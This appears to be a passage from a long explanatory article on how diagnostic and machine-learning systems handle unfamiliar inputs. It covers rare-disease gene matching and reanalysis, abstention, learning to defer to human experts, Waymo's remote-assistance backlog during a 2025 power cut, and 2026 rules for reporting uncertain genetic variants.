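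Doctors look for other patients through Matchmaker Exchange, a network of databases that started in 2015. One of these, GeneMatcher, connects doctors and researchers who enter the same candidate gene. *Considerations for reporting variants in novel candidate genes* urges laboratories that find such genes to join, and notes that GeneMatcher also lets patients and families take part.

*Leaving no patient behind!* reports that the exchange holds more than 13,000 genes from over 120,000 cases in 98 countries. About half of the submitted genes get a match, and about 15% of the matches succeed when the two sides compare their cases. With that many cases per gene, many matches would be expected to fail.

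The system can also miss matches, as *One-Sided Matching Portal (OSMP)* describes, because both sides must already have analysed their patient's data and picked out the gene. If the second child's genome is in an archive and nobody has flagged the gene, no match appears. One-sided matching avoids this problem by letting a researcher with a candidate gene search stored genomes directly. Most matches also arrive without details such as the exact variant or a full list of symptoms, so the two sides have to exchange these by email.

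The work slows after a promising match. *A gene-to-patient approach uplifts novel disease gene discovery* describes what one British project did next. The researchers asked each patient's doctor for current symptoms and consent to share them. They then added the patient to an existing series of similar cases or started a new one, and began experiments on the gene in frogs.

The Undiagnosed Diseases Network (UDN) uses fruit flies, worms and zebrafish to test genes suspected of causing patients' diseases. In zebrafish, researchers disable the gene and compare the resulting defects with the patient's symptoms. They also plan a stricter test of whether a healthy human copy of the gene corrects the defects while the patient's version does not. Between May 2017 and June 2023, the UDN's animal laboratories received 179 genes and accepted 103 for study. They got positive results for 54, and these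 results contributed to 22 papers on new disease genes, wider effects of known disease genes, or disease mechanisms.

A positive result shows that the variant disrupts the gene, or that the gene affects the animal, but not that the variant caused this child's illness. So the UDN's doctors often keep looking for more patients even after the experiments succeed.

### How often a second look finds the cause

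Most undiagnosed patients never enter such a programme, but their sequencing data can still be reanalysed. Three recent projects did this on a large scale.

Solve-RD pooled data from 6,004 undiagnosed families, mostly in Europe. *Genomic reanalysis of a pan-European rare-disease resource yields new diagnoses* (Laurie, Steyaert and colleagues, 2025) reports the findings of more than 300 specialists who reanalyzed the data. Talos, an open-source program from Australian and American researchers, automates most of the reanalysis. *Automated reanalysis of genomic data for rare disease diagnostics at scale* (2026) describes a test of it on 4,735 people. At Boston Children's Hospital, Rockowitz and colleagues trained a neural network to pick out suspicious variants, which two specialists and then the patient's doctor reviewed.

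| Project | Re-examined | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDN | 3,334 people | Specialist evaluation and new tests | 1,054 diagnosed (32%) |
| Solve-RD | 6,004 families | Systematic expert reanalysis of stored data | 506 diagnosed (8.4%) |
| Talos | 4,735 people | Automated reanalysis, then human review | 241 diagnoses (5.1%) |
| Boston | 2,144 patients | Neural network, then human review | 33 probable causes (1.5%) |

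Separate reviews by Solve-RD's experts, outside the systematic reanalysis, diagnosed another 249 families, or 4.1%.

The percentages can't be used to rank the methods, because programmes select and count patients differently. *International Undiagnosed Diseases Programs (UDPs)* calls such comparisons "not particularly informative" for this reason. The UDN, for example, chooses its patients and gives them new tests. The Boston pilot used deliberately strict filters and covered only patients whose original report listed no variants.

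The yield from reanalysis can be much higher when cases are selected. In *Diagnostic yield of 1000 trio analyses with exome and genome sequencing*, reanalysis solved 32 of 97 cases (33%), but those 97 were about a tenth of the laboratory's cases and probably not a random sample. A meta-analysis of 29 studies, cited in *Reanalysis of genomic data in rare disease*, found an average yield of 10% after about two years. For stored data from a broad group of patients, a yield of 5% to 10% seems reasonable to expect.

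### Making reanalysis routine

The main obstacle to reanalysis is the time it takes people. Solve-RD's experts spent an average of 43 minutes per family, or about eight and a half hours for each diagnosis the systematic reanalysis produced. In Boston, doctors had noted a plan for reanalysis in the records of 4,975 patients, but only 15% of them got it. Doctors had requested reanalysis from the laboratory for 9% of white patients, compared with 5% of patients in other groups. Rockowitz and colleagues cite a survey in which only one of 28 laboratories did any automated reanalysis.

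The tool Talos re-examines undiagnosed cases while giving people few variants to review. Microsoft's *Talos*, written by the tool's developers, reports that each run compares a patient's stored variants with the latest public lists of disease genes and classified variants. The first run returns a median of 1.3 candidates per family when both parents' data are available. Later runs return only variants whose evidence has changed, which came to about one per 200 patients each month.

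In two groups of patients whom experts had already analysed by hand, Talos found 90% and 87% of the diagnoses it was designed to find. Most of those it missed involved variants that had no supporting evidence in public databases and that experts had interpreted using family data or experiments.

The developers of Talos, an automated reanalysis tool, ran it monthly for 29 months. The first pass produced 92% of the diagnoses, and the later passes together added about 20. Those later diagnoses came an average of 32 days after new evidence appeared in a public database. According to VCGS's *Automated reanalysis using Talos*, the Australian laboratory now reanalyses the data of all eligible undiagnosed patients since 2019 every month unless they opt out.

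### New knowledge or a missed diagnosis

A late diagnosis may mean that science has advanced or that the first analysis was inadequate. Of the 241 Talos diagnoses, 78 depended on a newly discovered gene-disease link and 54 on new evidence about a particular variant. The other 109, or 45%, came from better analysis. Some of these involved types of variant that the first laboratory hadn't looked for, and others had been missed because the symptom filter was too narrow.

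Solve-RD gives a finer breakdown, by variant:

| Why earlier analyses hadn't identified the variant | Variants |
|---|---|
| Nobody had established the gene as a disease gene | 67 |
| ClinVar had no entry yet, or has changed it since | 117 |
| ClinVar already called it pathogenic, but it didn't seem to fit the patient | 70 |
| ClinVar had no entry, and Solve-RD's experts classified it themselves | 207 |
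| It was a type that needed special analysis, such as a large deletion | 88 |

New knowledge clearly explains the first two rows, about a third of the total. The cases in the third and fifth rows, a little under a third, could already have been found with different judgement or better tools. The 207 cases could belong to either group, since the experts may have had new evidence or just more experience.

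Only the first row resembles an unknown class, meaning a disease that was not on the list when the patient was tested. It accounts for at most 67 of 6,004 families, or about 1%. The equivalent for Talos is 78 of 4,735 people, or 1.6%. Adding diseases to the list does help, but most late diagnoses are of diseases that were already on it. Similarly, many of the brain tumours that an older classifier couldn't match belonged to familiar types.

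Whether a disease counts as "known" also depends on which list is used. Of the Talos diagnoses that relied on new gene-disease links, 59% involved links that OMIM, the standard catalogue of genetic diseases, hadn't yet recorded. Talos found them because it used a list whose curators update it faster.

Sometimes a case goes undiagnosed because the patient's symptoms were described incorrectly. Laurie and colleagues describe a patient whose legs and face were asymmetrical. Doctors thought the left side of the body was underdeveloped, when the right side had overgrown, so they never considered an overgrowth syndrome. Symptoms can also appear later. In their review *Diagnostic Yield of Sequencing for Prenatal Diagnosis of Fetal Structural Anomalies*, Lim, Gibbs and colleagues (2026) found studies in which new information about symptoms led to upgrades for 4.7% to 18.8% of reanalysed variants.

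Reanalysis can also overturn a diagnosis. Experts sometimes conclude that a gene doesn't cause the disease, or a larger population database shows that a supposedly harmful variant is common. A programme that reviews only its unsolved cases will miss these errors.

### AI tools and diseases missing from their data

Talos can't recognize a disease whose gene is missing from its list; it can only check the case again the next month. It is therefore a good way to catch up with discoveries, but it can't make them, and its 90% and 87% figures don't measure how well it works for patients with undescribed diseases.

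The Boston network has a subtler form of the same limitation. It learned from variants a laboratory had reported, and several of its inputs measure how well the patient's symptoms match the symptoms already linked to the gene. A gene with no known disease has few or no such symptoms to match. In testing, the network caught 83% of the pathogenic and likely pathogenic variants but only 32% of the VUS, even though its AUROC for VUS was 0.94. In the pilot, doctors judged three of the 42 flagged findings to be candidates in genes that still need evidence of a link to disease.

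Other tools compare patients with each other, so they don't need the disease to be on a list of known diseases. *Phenotype-first patient matching with SimPheny identifies diagnostic candidates beyond curated gene associations* describes a tool that matches people by their symptoms. It was developed on 2,214 UDN participants, who had a median of 16 symptom terms each. Solve-RD's patients had a median of six, which gives a matching program much less information to compare. SimPheny's benchmark consists of 404 people with a diagnosis, because the correct diagnosis is unknown for the 1,447 without one.

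*Phenotypic similarity-based approach for variant prioritization for unsolved rare disease* grouped unsolved Solve-RD cases in a similar way and found pathogenic or likely pathogenic variants in 8.8% of the 725 cases that fell into groups. A variant can be classified this way only if its gene has an established link to a disease, so most of these findings were also leads to known diseases.

In a fairer test, researchers would remove every mention of a disease from a tool's reference data, then see whether the tool still groups patients with that disease together or confidently gives them some other diagnosis. Without such a test, high accuracy on diagnosed patients is weak evidence of how well the tool handles undiagnosed ones.

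### Adding a class to a classifier

Machine-learning researchers have studied the same cycle of rejection, discovery and revision, which Abhijit Bendale and Terrance Boult named open-world recognition in 2015. Their system rejects unknown inputs, people label them, and the system learns the new classes without retraining from scratch. It represents each class by the average of its examples, so adding a class takes little more than computing another average.

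In 2022 Vaze and colleagues set a harder task, called generalized category discovery. The system gets some labelled images and many unlabelled ones, which may belong to known or unknown classes, and has to sort all the unlabelled images into classes. This is closer to real life, where nobody has separated the known classes from the unknown ones in advance. Their method groups similar images while forcing labelled images of the same class to stay together.

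Newer methods join rejection and grouping in one system. *Reason and Discovery* (2025) first checks whether the distinctive parts of an object relate to one another as they should in a known class. It mixes these relations across known classes to imitate unknown ones, which helps it decide where to draw the boundary. A second module then sorts the rejected images into groups. But a group is still only a suggestion, and turning it into a class takes several steps:

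1. **Store the rejected inputs.** The system should keep the original photo as well as its features, because retraining the network will change the features.
2. **Group them.** A clustering program puts inputs with similar features together.
3. **Check the groups.** People who know the subject look at the members and decide whether they share anything real.
4. **Add the class.** The developers name it, label enough examples, retrain the classifier and set new thresholds. They also test the old classes again, since a network that trains only on new examples can forget the old ones.
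5. **Go back.** The new version reruns the stored rejects, and also old inputs that the system accepted. Some chopsticks will be on file as forks.

### How grouping goes wrong

The program may not know how many groups to make. Suppose a cutlery sorter has rejected six utensils that measure 18, 20, 24, 26, 34 and 36 centimetres. The first four are chopsticks, two for children and two for adults, and the last two are ladles. A common method, k-means, chooses groups to minimize the total squared distance between each item and its group's average. The total is 267 with one group, 42 with two, 6 with three and zero with six. Adding groups never increases the minimum total, so minimizing it can't identify two as the right number. Three groups would put children's chopsticks in a separate class, and whether they belong in one depends on what the sorter is for.

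Groups can also form around the wrong feature. If half of the photos come from a dark kitchen, the program may group assorted utensils together because their photos are dark. If the classifier never learned the features that distinguish two unknown classes, as with the network that couldn't separate dogs from cats, the program will merge the two classes.

Most flagged cases may not be new diseases, as in the clinic where only 38 of 536 belonged to unknown classes. A faulty scanner could easily produce the tightest cluster among the flagged cases. The 38 might be spread over 20 diseases, with one or two cases each, and no clustering method can group a disease that has only one case. The obvious remedy is to pool cases from many clinics, as Matchmaker Exchange does for genes.

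The check in step 3 needs evidence that the program didn't use, because any group the program forms from a set of features will look distinct on those features, even if the group is meaningless. The geneticists' experiments avoid this circularity because a fish's defects played no part in matching the patients. For the chopsticks photos, a developer could ask the people who uploaded them what they were holding. A developer who can't reach anyone who knows what the photos show may have to leave the group unnamed.

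## Choosing between abstaining, flagging novelty and deferring

Naming a new disease or a new class can take years, but a system has to respond to each unfamiliar input when it arrives. It can abstain, flag the input as novel or defer, and each response can be wrong in a different way.

Abstaining indicates only that an answer would be unreliable. That claim is easy to defend, but the user doesn't learn what went wrong or what to do next.

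A novelty flag can be false, as 498 of the 536 flags were in the clinic example. A false flag could start a search for a rare disease in a patient who has a common one. But a correct flag shows the developers that a class is missing from the list, which an abstention alone doesn't.

Deferring to a person helps only if that person can do better than the system, and it takes up their time even if they can't. The dermatologists in the 2019 skin-lesion challenge, for example, recognized only 26% of the images of conditions missing from the list of categories.

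A system can also combine responses, for instance by flagging an input as unfamiliar and sending it to an expert.

### Matching the response to the reason

The best response depends on why the input doesn't fit.

| Reason | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The input is too poor to judge | A photo of a dark drawer | Request a better photo |
| It lies between two known classes | A spork | Offer both labels |
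| Its general kind is clear but the details aren't | A dinner fork or a dessert fork | Give the broader category, "fork" |
| It belongs to an unknown class | Chopsticks | Flag novelty, keep the photo, and defer if someone may know the object |
| It is outside the task | An electricity bill | Refuse the task |
| The question has no valid answer | The weekday of 30 February | Point out the false assumption |
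| The reason is unclear | An odd score and nothing else | Abstain or defer |

Often the system can't tell which row applies. *Abstaining Machine Learning* (Schuster, 2024) describes a dog-breed classifier given an image unlike anything in its training data. The image could show a cat, which belongs to none of the breeds, or a familiar breed in the snow, though all the training photos were taken in summer. A novelty flag would be right for the cat but wrong for the dog, because in that case the classifier needs more varied training photos.

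It therefore makes sense to try easy remedies first, such as taking a second photo to rule out a bad picture as the cause. For the six unmatched Swedish brain tumours whose samples contained few tumour cells, it would likewise have made more sense to request a better sample first than to search for a new disease.

When two or more labels remain plausible, the system can also use them to choose the reviewer. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) uses conformal prediction to list the plausible labels, then picks the expert who is best at telling them apart. If the list is melanoma and mole, the photo goes to the expert who confuses those two least. In tests on everyday photos and skin lesions, this cut the number of labelled examples needed from each expert by up to 91.3%. The method is weak on unknown classes, because every label on the list is then wrong and the photo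 may go to the wrong specialist.

### Falling back to a broader category

A system can report a broader category if the developer arranges its classes in a tree. It adds up the probabilities within each branch and reports the most specific label whose total reaches the threshold. The Heidelberg tumour classifier does this when it reports "glioblastoma" without a subtype.

Suppose a cutlery sorter gives a photo these probabilities: dinner fork 50%, dessert fork 35%, teaspoon 10% and tablespoon 5%. With a threshold of 80%, no single class passes, but the two forks total 85%, so the answer is "fork". If the forks had totalled only 60%, the answer would have been "cutlery", which always gets 100%.

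A classifier that falls back to broader categories should stop below the top of the tree. The top category accepts every input, so a cutlery classifier would label even an electricity bill as cutlery, which is a useless answer. The system still needs a separate test, such as a distance score, for inputs unlike anything in the training data.

With that test in place, a broader category can be right even for an unknown class. A gull of an unlisted species is still a gull, and a bird app that reports "gull, species unknown" gives a correct and useful answer. How useful a broad answer is depends on the decision. "Probably cancer" may be enough to order a biopsy but not to choose a drug.

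### Learning to defer

A system that defers well has to consider the expert's weaknesses as well as its own. Researchers call this learning to defer. The rule is to hand over an input when:

expert's expected loss + cost of consulting < model's expected loss

If every error has a loss of 1, the expected loss equals the chance of being wrong. For both photos in the table, a model has a 70% chance of being right, and consulting adds a loss of 0.05.

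| Photo | Expert's chance of being right | Loss if the model answers | Loss if the expert answers | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.30 | 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 | Defer |
| B | 60% | 0.30 | 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.45 | Keep |

A threshold on the model's confidence would treat the two photos alike. Chow's rule does this because it assigns every rejection the same penalty. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) treats abstention as a special case of deferral, with one expert and a constant penalty.

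The idea dates from 2018, when Madras, Pitassi and Zemel showed that a system could be more accurate and fairer if it took the expert's strengths and biases into account. In 2020 Mozannar and Sontag found a way to train the classifier and the deferral rule together. As Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, explain, their method gives the classifier one extra output, "defer", and uses this penalty for each training example:

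penalty = −log(share of the correct class) − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] × log(share of "defer")

The shares come from a softmax over all the outputs. The second term applies only when the expert was right, so training raises the "defer" score on the kinds of input the expert handles well. The system hands an input to the expert when "defer" has the highest score. CoDoC, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, applied the idea to medical images. It learned from past cases whether to rely on a diagnostic model's score or leave the case to a clinician.

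These methods learn from examples of known classes, so they can fail on unknown ones. Suppose the cutlery sorter gives a photo of chopsticks a 94% probability of being a fork, and the expert is right about 90% of ordinary cutlery. The loss from answering appears to be 0.06 and the loss from deferring 0.15, so the sorter answers "fork". *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) also notes that simple rules based on a model's score can fail when the inputs change or the experts are specialized.

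One repair is to put the chance of an unknown class into the formula. Suppose a novelty test puts that chance at 40%. The sorter can be right only if the object is known, so its expected loss is 1 − 0.6 × 0.94 = 0.44. The loss from deferring depends on how well the expert recognizes objects that aren't on the sorter's list:

| Expert's chance of recognizing an unknown object | Loss if the expert answers, including 0.05 for consulting |
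|---|---|
| 50% | 1 − (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5) + 0.05 = 0.31 |
| 10% | 1 − (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) + 0.05 = 0.47 |

The sorter should defer to the expert who recognizes half of the unknown objects. Deferring to the other expert is slightly worse than answering, and both are poor options. If the penalty for abstaining is less than 0.44, the sorter should abstain, and it can flag the photo for later study.

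### Experts with queues and bad mornings

Recent work no longer assumes that an expert is always available. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model whose doubtful answers join a queue for human review. Each deferral makes later cases wait longer, so the system should defer only if the expected harm from an error exceeds the full burden of a review, including that delay.

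In their main experiments, the penalty was 1 for an error, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. Reviewers finished about one question for every three that arrived. With these numbers, their formula implies that the system should not defer an answer with more than a 69% chance of being right when the queue is empty, and this limit falls as the queue grows.

Each model's confidence score was the share of 20 attempts that gave the same answer. This score was a poor measure of accuracy on medical exam questions. When all 20 attempts agreed, one small model was right 79% of the time and an even smaller one 68%. A policy that treated the scores as probabilities of being correct had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best learning policy, which estimated the model's accuracy from completed reviews.

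That policy starts out pessimistic about the model because the system finds out whether an answer was right only if it defers the question. If it trusts the model too early, it stops collecting the evidence that would correct the mistake. An unknown class that the model labels confidently could stay hidden in the same way.

Saketos and colleagues assume that the experts are always right, but Mou and colleagues do not. They cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Their system learns how an expert's accuracy changes over a session and adjusts to the expert's recent right and wrong answers.

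Accounting for time raised accuracy by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points in a test that replayed the real answers of three people who had labelled small photos. The smallest gain could be due to chance. The improvement was clearer with a simulated radiologist reading chest X-rays, but the researchers had exaggerated the fatigue so that differences between methods would show.

Other systems account for limits on the experts they defer to. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) tracks how much work the expert has already done and keeps coverage near a target. Dang (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, allows for experts whose availability changes with their shifts.

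The experiments by Saketos, Mou and their colleagues provide little evidence about experts who fail on unknown classes, because every image or question had an answer among the known classes. The chest X-ray test even left out findings whose labels were marked uncertain. A hospital would have to measure its reviewers on unfamiliar cases separately, for instance by mixing in old cases that somebody later solved.

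The hospital can also check whether deferral improves accuracy. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to do this. If the hospital has both the model's and the expert's answers for the deferred cases, it can compare them directly. If it has only the expert's answers, it can compare cases just on either side of the deferral threshold, which should be alike except for who decided. The second method measures the effect only near the threshold, so it can't show how well reviewers handle the strangest inputs.

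### Sixty flags and twenty review places

Suppose a skin-lesion program receives 1,000 photos a day and flags 60 of them, but the dermatologists have time to review only 20. The table gives invented figures for three groups of flagged photos. Expected harm is the chance that the program's best label is wrong, multiplied by the harm if nobody corrects it.

| Group | Photos | Novelty score | Chance of a wrong label | Harm if wrong | Expected harm per photo |
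|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scars | 20 | 0.95 | 90% | 1 | 0.9 |
| Unusual growths | 15 | 0.80 | 40% | 20 | 8.0 |
| Blurred photos | 25 | 0.70 | 30% | 5 | 1.5 |

The total expected harm is 175.5 units. If the clinic ranks the photos by novelty score, all 20 photos the dermatologists see are of scars. Even if they correct every error, that prevents 18 units of harm, about 10% of the total. If the clinic ranks the photos by expected harm, the dermatologists see all 15 growths and five blurred photos, which prevents 127.5 units, or 73%.

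Raising the novelty threshold until only 20 photos are left doesn't help, because those 20 would be the ones showing scars. Letting the other 40 wait doesn't work either, because after five days the backlog would be 200 photos, or ten days' work.

The harm figures are bound to be rough, but the order doesn't depend much on them. The growths would still come first if the harm from a wrong label were 5 instead of 20. The order depends more on how many wrong labels a review can correct. If the dermatologists could correct only a quarter of the wrong labels on growths, each review would prevent 2 units of harm, still more than for any other group. If they could correct only a tenth, each review would prevent 0.8 units, and a biopsy would serve those patients better than another look at the same photo.

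The blurred photos don't need a dermatologist yet because the program can request new ones, which frees five places. The clinic could use two or three of these for scars, since a few reviews might show that "scar" is missing from the program's list. Adding it could remove up to 20 flags a day, so the novelty score can help improve the program. The remaining places could go to random photos from the 940 that the program didn't flag, because an unknown condition that the program labels confidently will never appear in either ranking.

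### When waiting is also a decision

The diagnosis of a skin lesion can usually wait a day, but a self-driving car in traffic can't withhold a decision, because standing still is also an action and may be dangerous. Such systems need a safe default, an action that developers choose in advance for cases where the system is uncertain. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that these cars generally stop and request remote assistance when they are unsure what to do.

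A power cut that affected nearly a third of San Francisco in December 2025 severely tested this default. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but sometimes request confirmation before going on. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. So many requests came at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

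Another article in Fortune (2025) describes cars that stopped in place or pulled over with their hazard lights on, and quotes a local report that they were blocking intersections. Waymo then suspended the service, had its cars pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves. Waymo therefore had three defaults: taking turns at the dark signal, stopping and requesting help, and parking the whole fleet.

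Stopping may be a good default for one confused car but not when hundreds are confused at once. Suppose a fleet normally makes 50 requests an hour and its staff can answer 100. If an outage raises requests to 1,000 an hour, after one hour 900 are waiting, which is nine hours' work. Average demand is a poor guide to staffing because an unfamiliar situation can affect every car at the same time. According to a post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were also blocking each other. Staff may then have to move particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

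Waymo's remedy was to give its cars more information about outages so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. That should help in the next power cut, but the next unfamiliar situation may be different. A more general precaution would be to set a time limit on each request and specify what the car does if no answer comes, including where it may stop.

### Does it matter how the system abstains?

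Schuster, a philosopher, distinguishes systems by where the decision to abstain takes place. In an attached system, a component separate from the classifier makes this decision, either by screening inputs before the classifier runs or by checking the classifier's confidence afterwards. In a merged system, abstaining is one of the classifier's own outputs, learned along with the classes, as with Mozannar and Sontag's "defer" output. Developers can teach a merged system to abstain by labelling some training examples "abstention", or by giving abstentions a small penalty and errors a larger one.

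Schuster argues that merged systems are preferable, for three reasons:

- They come closer to what philosophers call suspending judgment. Asked for the breed of a dog, a merged system responds to that question by abstaining. An attached system picks a breed, then answers a different question, whether the pick is certain enough.
- They abstain more autonomously, because they learn when to do it. In an attached system, a programmer often sets the rule.
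- They can give better explanations. An attached system can report only that its confidence was too low, while a merged one can point to the features of the image that led it to abstain.

The argument about explanations has some experimental support. Schuster describes a merged classifier whose developers scrambled the labels of all monkey photos in its training data. The classifier learned to abstain on monkeys, and a heat map of the image areas that led it to abstain highlighted typical monkey features.

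But the training data included many monkeys. The classifier could not learn about a class missing from that data, so its abstention output may not respond to that class at all. Schuster recognizes that screening inputs beforehand works particularly well for outliers, and that explaining why a system rejected an outlier is trivial in any design. The case for merged systems is therefore strongest for ambiguous inputs and weakest for unknown classes.

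Giving a classifier an extra class for abstaining doesn't guarantee that it abstains on the right inputs. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* describes one such design, in which a fixed reward sets how often the classifier abstains. Nothing in that training explicitly steers the abstentions towards harder images.

The comparison by Zhang and colleagues tests fairly directly whether the distinction matters for language models. Merging did little to improve the choice of which answers to withhold, and it reduced the developer's control, because an abstention rate set in training is hard to change afterwards, even with new instructions.

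A clinic with 20 review places needs that control because it may have 30 places one day and ten the next. Staff changes raise a similar problem, since Bary and colleagues point out that existing learning-to-defer systems are sensitive to changes in the group of experts and can need costly retraining. For unknown inputs and limited reviewers, an attached system is usually the better choice, even if it only imitates suspended judgment. It is less autonomous, but a hospital may well prefer a rule its own staff can read and adjust.

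## What a report of an unclassified input should say

Whether a system abstains, flags novelty or defers, someone has to read the result and act on it. A doctor who reads "no diagnosis" might take it as good news, order a biopsy or put the case aside. Genetics laboratories have had this problem for decades with variants of uncertain significance (VUS), and for most of that time they set their own reporting policies. In July 2026, ACMG (2026) announced guidance meant to make VUS reports more consistent and harder to misread.

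### The 2026 rules for uncertain variants

The statement, by Mighton and colleagues, is voluntary. Its main rules are these:

- Report a VUS if it could explain the patient's symptoms, or a family history that points to a genetic disease.
- In general, withhold it if the person has no symptoms, for example in population screening or the sequencing of healthy newborns.
- Name the subclass (VUS-low, VUS-mid or VUS-high) and explain the terms.
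- Consider moving unlikely explanations to a separate section. Laboratories may even omit VUS-low variants where a test seldom finds a cause and follow-up would seldom help, as in most testing for inherited cancer.
- State which evidence would change the result. If proof that neither parent has the variant would make it pathogenic, the report should recommend testing the parents.
- Share the variant and the evidence through ClinVar, even if the variant stays off the patient's report.
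- Update the report when the classification changes.

Laboratories that can't update every report should start with the least expected changes, such as when a pathogenic variant is reclassified as uncertain or benign. They should then update reports in which a variant of uncertain significance has received a firm classification. Changes from "likely pathogenic" to "pathogenic" can wait.

A gene of uncertain significance is the closest thing in genetics to an unknown class. Mighton and colleagues would report a variant of uncertain significance in such a gene only if the gene is a strong candidate for the patient's disease and the variant shows signs of being harmful.

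British laboratories are more cautious about variants of uncertain significance (VUS) in general. According to *Genomic testing for RET in the clinic* (Izatt, 2025), they consider reporting a VUS only if it already has strong evidence behind it and further evidence could reclassify it as pathogenic or likely pathogenic.

### Why symptoms matter

The first two rules depend mainly on prior probability, the starting probability in the points system. A variant with five points has an 81% chance of being pathogenic at the usual starting probability, but only about a 4% chance in a healthy person whose starting probability is 0.1%. If a laboratory reported these variants to 100 such people, about 96 would worry, and perhaps have more tests, because of a variant that is not pathogenic.

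When a patient is sick, reporting an uncertain variant also lets doctors collect more evidence about it. Many disease-causing variants occur in only one family, so if the laboratory doesn't mention the variant, nobody will test the relatives whose results could show whether it causes the disease.

The decision to report a variant of uncertain significance (VUS) depends on the consequences of reporting or withholding it, as in Chow's rule, as well as on the prior probability that it is harmful. If one partner in a couple carries a disease-causing variant, a VUS in the same gene in the other partner is no more likely to be harmful than it would be in anyone else. Mighton and colleagues still allow laboratories to report it if it is VUS-high and the person consents, because few couples are in this position and further tests are available to them.

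### The survey of 828 people

In 2024, Mighton and colleagues surveyed 828 people in 43 countries, nearly 90% of them clinicians or laboratory staff, about their draft recommendations for reporting a variant of uncertain significance (VUS). Most respondents agreed with almost all the recommendations on when to report a VUS. The exception was for chromosome tests after birth, where only 46% agreed that laboratories should withhold a VUS unrelated to symptoms or family history. More than 60% supported separate sections and naming the subclasses.

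The 36 patients and patient advocates generally wanted laboratories to report variants of uncertain significance (VUS) in more situations than the professionals did. Mighton and colleagues accept that a laboratory could, in rare cases, let people choose, but they think the counselling this requires makes it impractical for most tests. The survey can't show what most patients want, because it included so few people and recruited them all through advocacy organizations. It also measured opinions about the rules rather than whether the rules work.

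One possible compromise is to report an uncertain finding later, if its meaning becomes known. In focus groups for *Tension between the need for certainty and numerous uncertainties*, a German study of newborn screening, health professionals opposed reporting variants of uncertain significance (VUS), but one mother wanted to hear about an earlier VUS if its meaning later became known. An AI system could similarly keep an image it can't classify and tell the patient once someone identifies what it shows.

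### What readers do with an uncertain result

A variant of uncertain significance (VUS) shouldn't change a patient's treatment, but sometimes it may. In women with breast cancer, disease-causing variants in the genes BRCA1 and BRCA2 greatly raise the risk of another cancer, which can justify removing both breasts. *Gaps in Incorporating Germline Genetic Testing Into Treatment Decision-Making* (Kurian, Li and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of women with early breast cancer and 377 of their surgeons. Among surgeons with the fewest breast cancer patients, 50% reported managing a VUS in these genes the same way as a disease-causing variant, compared with 24% of surgeons with the most.

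The table shows the estimated chance that a typical patient had both breasts removed. It comes from 666 women who had genetic tests.

| Test result | Higher risk before the test | Average risk before the test |
|---|---|---|
| Disease-causing variant | 80% | 85% |
| VUS | 43% | 51% |
| No variant found | 34% | 42% |

Of the women with a variant of uncertain significance (VUS), 51% had the operation, compared with 42% of similar women without any variant. The VUS accounts for at most that nine-point difference, and only about 60 women in the study had one.

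Later studies disagree about whether there is a difference. *Influence of Variant of Uncertain Significance (VUS) Genetic Testing Results* (Nunez, Govind and colleagues, 2026) cites two later studies by Kurian's group that found practically none. In its own sample of women in Florida who could have had a smaller operation, 23 of 91 with a VUS (25%) had both breasts removed, compared with 35 of 235 with a negative result (15%). (The 39.7% and 24.8% in the abstract are the shares of women in each surgery group who had a VUS.) After adjustment for age, cancer stage and other factors, women with a VUS had about twice the odds of having the larger operation, with an uncertainty range of 1.1 to 4.4 times. Nunez and colleagues couldn't find out how anyone had explained the results to the women.

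*Risk Tier, Variant Certainty, and Real-World Care Patterns in Breast Cancer Patients* reviews more of these conflicting studies and suggests that the effect depends on things like counselling and access to genetics experts, which seems the fairest reading.

Some readers understand the words and still draw the wrong conclusion. In *Understanding of BRCA VUS genetic results by breast cancer specialists*, 84% of 155 British specialists correctly interpreted a report of a variant of uncertain significance (VUS), and none called the variant pathogenic. Surgeons did worst, at 74%. *Communication about genetic testing with breast and ovarian cancer patients* describes a study of 17 patients who remembered that their VUS was uninformative, but 77% of them interpreted it as pathogenic, and about half of those had risk-reducing surgery within a year. The study is very small, but it suggests that a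 report should state what to do as well as define "uncertain".

### When a classification changes later

An updated genetic report may reach the doctor who ordered the test but not the patient. *Reclassification Is All You Missed* (Ravi, Nie and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 40% of cancer genetic counsellors and 12.5% of oncologists said they often contact patients again after a reclassification.

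PRISM, a language-model system described in November 2026, searches Reddit for people whose old genetic results might now be interpreted differently. It searched 3.9 million posts in 32 health communities and found 11,253 that seemed to discuss such a result. Most of these posts had no uncertain result that PRISM could look up, and another 1,471 named a variant it couldn't identify in ClinVar. It could match only 399 to a classification, and 123 of those classifications seemed to have changed.

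Most of the 123 apparent changes were probably not real. PRISM had compared one laboratory's old classification with ClinVar's current overall classification, so a disagreement between laboratories could look like a change. When Ravi and colleagues checked archived copies of ClinVar, only 45 of the 123 had changed or first appeared after the person's test. The study can't show how many patients are unaware of a change, since the people who posted may already have heard about it.

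PRISM also drafted messages to these people, but the researchers sent none. A clinician reviewed 30 drafts and judged that 27 described the change correctly but only 15 were fit to send. Some of the others were repetitive, contained inconsistent advice on whom to see, or included speculation about what a doctor might do.

### How people respond when an AI system abstains

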